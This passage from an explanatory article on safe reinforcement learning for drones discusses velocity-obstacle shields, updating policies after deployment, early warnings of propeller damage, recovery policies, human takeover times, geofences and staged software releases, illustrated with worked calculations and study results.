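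The policy receives distances to fixed obstacles and the positions, sizes and velocities of moving ones, but no camera images. Xu and colleagues chose these inputs because they differ little between simulation and reality.

The shield is a safety filter based on *velocity obstacles*. A pedestrian's velocity obstacle is the set of drone velocities that would lead to a collision within a chosen time if the pedestrian's velocity stayed the same. If the policy commands a velocity in any of these sets, the shield searches for the closest velocity outside all of them.

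Suppose a drone flies at 2 metres per second straight towards someone standing 4 metres away, and their centres must stay at least 1 metre apart. The forbidden directions form a cone whose half-angle has a sine of 1/4, or about 14.5 degrees. To leave the cone, the drone must change its velocity by at least 2 × 1/4 = 0.5 metres per second. If the person walks towards the drone at 1 metre per second, the closing speed is 3 metres per second and the minimum change rises to 0.75 metres per second. If the drone waits until they are 2 metres apart, the minimum change doubles to 1.5 metres per second.

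Xu and colleagues tested the finished policy in a different simulator, with 20 runs in each type of environment.

| Obstacles | Collisions per run without shield | Collisions per run with shield |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Moving | 2.70 | 0.85 |
| Both | 4.60 | 2.10 |

The shield cut collisions by 69% among moving obstacles but by only 32% among fixed ones. Among fixed obstacles, a conventional planner without learning did better, with 0.45 collisions per run. When both kinds of obstacle were present, the drone collided about twice per run even with the shield. Xu and colleagues say they made these environments much harder than real ones to find the system's limits.

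They also flew a real quadrotor among fixed obstacles while pedestrians walked towards it. They report that it avoided collisions and reached its destinations, but not how many flights they made, so the result cannot establish a collision rate.

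## Controllers that keep learning after deployment

A frozen policy such as NavRL's responds to a given situation the same way on its thousandth flight as on its first, but the drone changes as propellers chip, motors wear and batteries lose capacity. The operator can accept a growing mismatch between the policy and the drone, or let the policy keep learning, either on the ground or in the air.

| Arrangement | When the policy changes | Who can test a change before it flies | Main danger |
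|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy | Never | Engineers, once | The drone no longer matches its training |
| Updates between flights, from logged data | On the ground | Engineers, before each release | One bad update reaches many drones |
| Updates in flight | At any moment | Nobody | A bad update acts before anyone notices |

Updating a controller between flights is mostly a safe compromise, but the flight logs only record what the old policy did. If the new policy prefers a route that isn't in the logs, it ends up exploring that route by accident, as Abbeel and Ng's learner did. The one real advantage of updating during flight is speed, which matters when a drone chips a propeller over a river and can't wait to be retrained after landing.

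### Adapting and exploring

Adaptation means adjusting commands to wind, damage or a shifted load, using measurements the drone collects anyway, whereas exploration means sending commands to gain information. Suppose a drone's parcel slips to the left. The drone starts to tilt, and the controller raises the thrust on that side until the drone is level again. An ordinary PID controller does this without learning, by responding to accumulated error. An exploring controller might also rock the drone from side to side to measure how the loose parcel has changed its response. That could improve control later, but it reduces the safety margin when the margin is already small.

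A frozen policy can still adapt. One trained under varied gravity, for example, corrects its thrust whenever its velocity is wrong. A policy can also update itself in flight without exploring, if it learns only from commands it would have sent anyway.

Adaptation is also risky because a controller that compensates well for damage hides it. Van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2026), in *Early warning signals for loss of control in complex systems*, point out that a controller can keep a machine on course until it is suddenly close to instability. They cite Sriwijaya Air flight SJ-182, which crashed shortly after take-off in January 2021. The accident report attributed the loss of control to accumulated faults, combined with overcompensation and delayed reactions by the control systems.

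### What a test hall leaves out

*Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "intervention-requiring failures" for those that a robot cannot undo by itself, such as breaking a glass or knocking an object out of reach. Most failures of a delivery drone in service are of this kind. In a test hall, somebody returns the drone to the start after a bad trial, but in service nobody is standing by to fetch it from a roof.

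People below a drone that keeps learning after deployment have not agreed to take part in its training. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) make the same objection to testing self-driving cars on public roads. The company puts pedestrians and other drivers at risk to collect data for its navigation system.

Hardware ages too. Van Beers, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of resilience for autonomous control systems*, warn that partial faults and ordinary wear can leave a safety method poorly matched to the machine it protects. For instance, a safety filter may still calculate braking distance from the thrust the motors had when they were new.

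When a fleet of drones shares what it learns, a mistake can spread to every drone at about the same time. Raji and Dobbe describe how Tesla trained new models on data from its customers' cars and then updated all the vehicles together. Sharing data from one drone's near miss can also help the rest of the fleet improve. If each drone learned separately in flight, a mistake would stay with one aircraft, but engineers would have to check a different policy for each drone.

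### Drones that detect their own damage

*Early warning signals for loss of control in complex systems*, published in *PNAS*, describes drone experiments that tested detection only. The team calculated the warning signal after the flights, and no drone used it to change how it flew. The Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Україна wrongly reported, in *Дрони навчилися "відчувати" біль* ("Drones have learned to 'feel' pain"), that the algorithm changes the flight mode in the air to compensate for a defect, much as an injured person limps.

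The signal depends on *critical slowing down*, the tendency of a system close to instability to recover more slowly from small disturbances. As a simplified model, suppose that a fraction φ of any disturbance in a rotor's speed is left after each measurement:

$$x_{t+1} = \varphi\,x_t + \text{noise}$$

A disturbance halves with every measurement if φ is 0.5, and every six to seven measurements if φ is 0.9. If φ reaches 1, the disturbance never dies away. The correlation between successive measurements, called the lag-1 autocorrelation, gives an estimate of φ without a model of the drone. Van Beers and colleagues measured rotor speed 500 times a second, removed slow trends and calculated this correlation over a 0.6-second sliding window.

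Researchers damaged the blade tips of one propeller at a time on an autonomous quadrotor. With 30% damage, the drone consistently lost control. With 15%, it occasionally lost control in demanding conditions. With 10%, it still followed its path almost as closely as an undamaged drone, and an observer would have seen nothing wrong.

The autocorrelation rose with the damage. The team took the median for each rotor on each flight and compared random pairs of these medians, one from a damaged drone and one from an undamaged drone. The damaged drone had the higher median in 59% of pairs at 10% damage and 76% at 15%, where chance would give 50%. Three of the four rotors were always undamaged, which weakens the comparison, but a single reading at 10% damage is still poor evidence, and moderate wind can also raise the autocorrelation. An operator who compares many flights of the same drone has a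 better chance of spotting the trend.

This method does not use reinforcement learning. It requires only a set of normal flights beforehand to establish a baseline, which would be misleading if the drone was nearly unstable when new. The operator also can't tell from the signal which part has failed or how much more damage the drone can take. Van Beers and colleagues suggest that a warning could prompt an operator to stop and inspect the drone. They describe automatic reconfiguration in flight as more speculative.

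Damage tolerance also depended on the controller. Adding sensors for autonomy had made the drone more fragile. A similar quadrotor with simpler software for a human pilot could still hover with 55% blade damage, because that software relies less on the accelerometers, which a damaged propeller shakes.

*Critical slowing down for predicting controller induced loss of control in quadrotors* (Van Beers, Solanki and colleagues, 2026) uses this signal to predict how long a drone has before it loses control. The team used recordings of small quadrotors that a very fast spin had made unstable, and counted control as lost once a drone had rolled or pitched past 90 degrees. Their forecaster gave up to 0.9 seconds of warning, and an average of about 0.44 seconds on a 56-gram drone. On a larger drone, it predicted all 34 losses of control but also raised a false alarm on 2 of 11 normal flights. It worked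 almost as well when the team gave it no examples of lost control and assumed that the autocorrelation would lie between 0.9 and 1. This is useful because nobody has to crash a drone to collect the data. But again the drones did not act on the warnings, so the results don't show how many of them could have recovered.

### Predicting failure and handing over

A *recovery policy* is a separate policy that takes over when failure is predicted and returns the machine to safety. Unlike the safety filters described earlier, which correct a command using a model of the vehicle, this arrangement usually learns both the prediction and the response from examples. Before each command, the predictor adds up the chances of failure over the next few steps, with later ones counting for less:

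$$C_H = \sum_{i=0}^{H} \gamma_{\text{risk}}^{\,i}\; P(\text{failure at step } t+i)$$

If the discounted sum of predicted risks is within a chosen limit, the task policy's command goes ahead. Otherwise the recovery policy acts. For example, predicted risks of 1%, 3% and 6% over three steps, with a discount of 0.9 per step, add up to about 8.6%. A limit of 5% would therefore trigger a recovery, even though the immediate risk is only 1%.

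Li and colleagues tested this on a Franka robot arm, not a drone. The arm had to push an object past a wall, push one around an obstacle that a person kept moving, and knock a ball towards a target. Before training, people steered the arm by remote control to record successes, recoveries from near-failures, and failures, which took 30 to 60 minutes per task. The team trained the predictor and the recovery policy on these recordings, then froze both. Only the task policy kept learning, because failures were too rare to retrain the recovery policy safely.

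Over 50 training episodes per task, the arm had 73.1% fewer failures needing intervention than it did with the same learning algorithm but no safeguards. Each failing step is counted separately, so a long failure adds more to the total than a short one.

Li and colleagues also report an average performance gain of 11.3%. Their scores show that this is how much the protected learner improved from the start to the end of training, not how far it outperformed the unprotected learner. The unprotected learner gained about 15% by the same measure, though it started from lower scores, and the protected learner finished ahead on two of the three tasks. The experiment is therefore good evidence that recovery reduced failures without ruining the learning, but weak evidence that it improved the learning.

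In simulation the reduction was smaller, at 43.6%, and the protected robots still failed in roughly 900 to 3,400 episodes per task over a million steps. When the team replaced the separate recovery policy with a planner that searched for safe actions in the learned model, failures rose on all four simulated tasks and more than doubled on the one with a rolling ball.

A predictor can also be wrong without any sign of it, especially in situations missing from its data. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) therefore triggers the recovery policy when the predicted risk is high or when there is too little evidence behind the prediction. Its network estimates both at once, which took 2.6 milliseconds on a powerful desktop graphics card, compared with 8.2 for an ensemble of the kind Kahn and colleagues used. MonoRace's policy sends a command every 2 milliseconds, so even on that hardware the faster check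 would be too slow for it.

This system has not flown either. Shithil and Liu tested it on two simulated manipulation tasks and on a Franka arm that learned to plug in a USB connector. Each method trained on the real arm for three sessions of three hours.

| Method | Unsafe events per session | Success after training |
|---|---|---|
| No recovery policy | 56 | 71% |
| Recovery when predicted risk is high | 35 | 68% |
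| Recovery when risk or uncertainty is high | 15 | 83% |

The reduction compared with the recovery method in the second row was 57.1% on the real arm but only 30.0% and 13.4% on the simulated tasks. Fifteen events in three hours is still one every 12 minutes, and Shithil and Liu state that their method does not guarantee zero violations. Their predictor also became less reliable when conditions changed. On the USB task, it caught 82% of unsafe attempts in familiar conditions but only 57% after the team added distracting objects and rearranged the cables. A drone that learns in service would constantly meet such changes.

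These methods would be harder to use on a drone. The real arms made only five or ten decisions a second, and an arm can usually stop and hold still, whereas a drone has to stay in the air while it recovers. Collecting examples would also be risky. Shithil and Liu used 200 recorded recoveries from near-failures on the USB task, and a pilot who tried to record 200 near-crashes would probably crash some of the time. Hermeler and colleagues avoided this problem by training REFLEX in simulation from recorded collisions. Its failures after handing control back show that the return to normal flight needs as much testing as the recovery.

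### A person as the last safeguard

Many learning systems rely on a human who can take over. With a drone, the first obstacle is that the human may have too little time. Suppose the drone flies at 10 metres per second towards a wall 15 metres away and can brake at 8 m/s². Braking takes 6.25 metres, which leaves 8.75 metres, or just under 0.9 seconds, for the operator to notice the danger, decide and move the stick, and for the radio to carry the command. If the operator needs a full second, the drone hits the wall at about 4.5 metres per second. At half the initial speed, the operator would have 2.7 seconds.

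Loss of control leaves even less time. On the 56-gram drone, the warning came an average of 0.44 seconds before the drone tipped over. That is very short for a person, but the drone's control loop runs 4,000 times a second, so its software could complete about 1,760 cycles in that time.

The second obstacle is the need for human attention. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, argue that constant supervision does not scale, because operators get tired, respond inconsistently and cost money for every hour of training. They replaced the supervisor of a robot arm with simple rules based on one recorded demonstration. If the arm strays more than 2 centimetres from the recorded path, the software can guide it back. If it gets stuck near the object, it returns to a safe point and replays the next part of the recording. On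 five of six tasks, the arm reached a 100% success rate at least as quickly as one with a human supervisor. A drone could use a known clear route in the same way, provided that the route has stayed clear since it was recorded.

Raji and Dobbe draw a broader conclusion from two fatal car crashes. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, while the operator behind the wheel was looking at a phone. Managers could review recordings of operators but rarely did, and US crash investigators blamed an inadequate safety culture. In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a truck in Florida. The driver could have overridden the system but did not, and the investigators listed overreliance on automation among the causes.

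News coverage focused on what the software had failed to recognise. Raji and Dobbe object that both companies were in effect testing unfinished products on the public, so recognition errors were to be expected. The safeguards meant to catch those errors worked technically, but people did not use them properly. On this view, better exploration algorithms address the smaller part of the problem, and researchers should pay more attention to how companies build, supervise and maintain their systems.

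The West Bridgford accident supports them, because no learning method would have corrected the pilot's checklist.

But two crashes are too few to show which kind of failure matters more, and the argument is weaker for drones than for cars because it assumes that an attentive person could have prevented the accident. With less than half a second of warning, a person can't take over in time, however good the safety culture is, so the protection has to come from the software or the choice of where to fly. Better algorithms also change the supervisor's job, sometimes for the worse. A supervisor who has to step in every 12 minutes probably stays alert, but one who has to step in once in 500 hours has little reason to keep watching and may look at a phone instead.

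The two approaches also depend on each other, because even a careful operator needs instruments to detect damage, and a warning is useless if the operator clears it and flies on.

### Limits around a system that may be wrong

Operators can limit the harm from a bad update without knowing in advance what will be wrong with it. The simplest limit is height. Suppose a faulty command makes the drone tumble for *t* seconds without useful thrust, after which a recovery policy levels it and brakes with rotors that can lift twice its weight. The height it needs is

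$$h = \tfrac{1}{2}g t^2 + \frac{(g t)^2}{2g} = g t^2$$

where *g* is 9.81 m/s². One second of tumbling takes about 10 metres and two seconds take 39, so slow detection is expensive.

Height helps a drone only if its recovery works. Ignoring air resistance, a drone flying horizontally at 10 metres per second that loses all thrust lands 14 metres further on from a height of 10 metres, and 29 metres further on from 40 metres. A drone that is still learning therefore needs both height and a wide empty area below it.

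A *geofence* is a boundary that software stops the drone from crossing. Van Beers and colleagues mention a project in which control barrier functions kept a quadrotor inside a three-dimensional geofence at speeds of up to 28 metres per second. They add that such methods limit the drone's position and tilt but not how fast its body and motors rotate, so a disturbance can still push it into a state it cannot recover from. A drone in a "flyaway", an uncontrolled climb caused by violent swings in rotor speed, will not turn back at a boundary. An automatic motor cut-out can end the climb, but the drone may still land outside the protected zone, as the Durham swarm drone did. The empty area must extend beyond the fence by at least the distance that a drone can fall.

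For updates between flights, operators can use a *staged release*, in which a few drones fly the new version before the others receive it. Suppose each drone in a fleet of 1,000 makes ten flights a day, and an update contains a fault that causes a crash on one flight in 500. If every drone receives the update overnight, the operator should expect 20 crashes on the first day. If only ten drones receive it, the operator should expect one crash every five days.

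The small group can also miss the fault, because it has a 37% chance of completing those five days, or 500 flights, without a crash. The operator would have to wait about 15 days for a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash, but could detect the fault sooner by tracking less serious events. If the same fault makes the recovery policy take over on one flight in ten, the small group should produce about ten takeovers on the first day. The operator needs to know how many takeovers the old version caused, and somebody has to read the logs, which is the kind of routine work that Raji and Dobbe found neglected.

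If a new version of the policy does worse, the operator can go back to the old one in a *rollback*. This is quick, but it restores only the software, and after months of wear the old policy may no longer suit the drone. Holzapfel and colleagues' event-triggered resets have the same weakness.

Rollback and staged release both work poorly for updates in flight. The drone can switch back to a stored copy of its last tested policy, but only if a monitor detects the problem in time, and a staged release is impossible when every aircraft generates its own updates. The alternative is to restrict what an update may change, as Tsai and colleagues did with their list of certified controllers. A drone that learns this way can adjust how strongly it reacts to a gust, but it cannot learn a manoeuvre that is not on the list.
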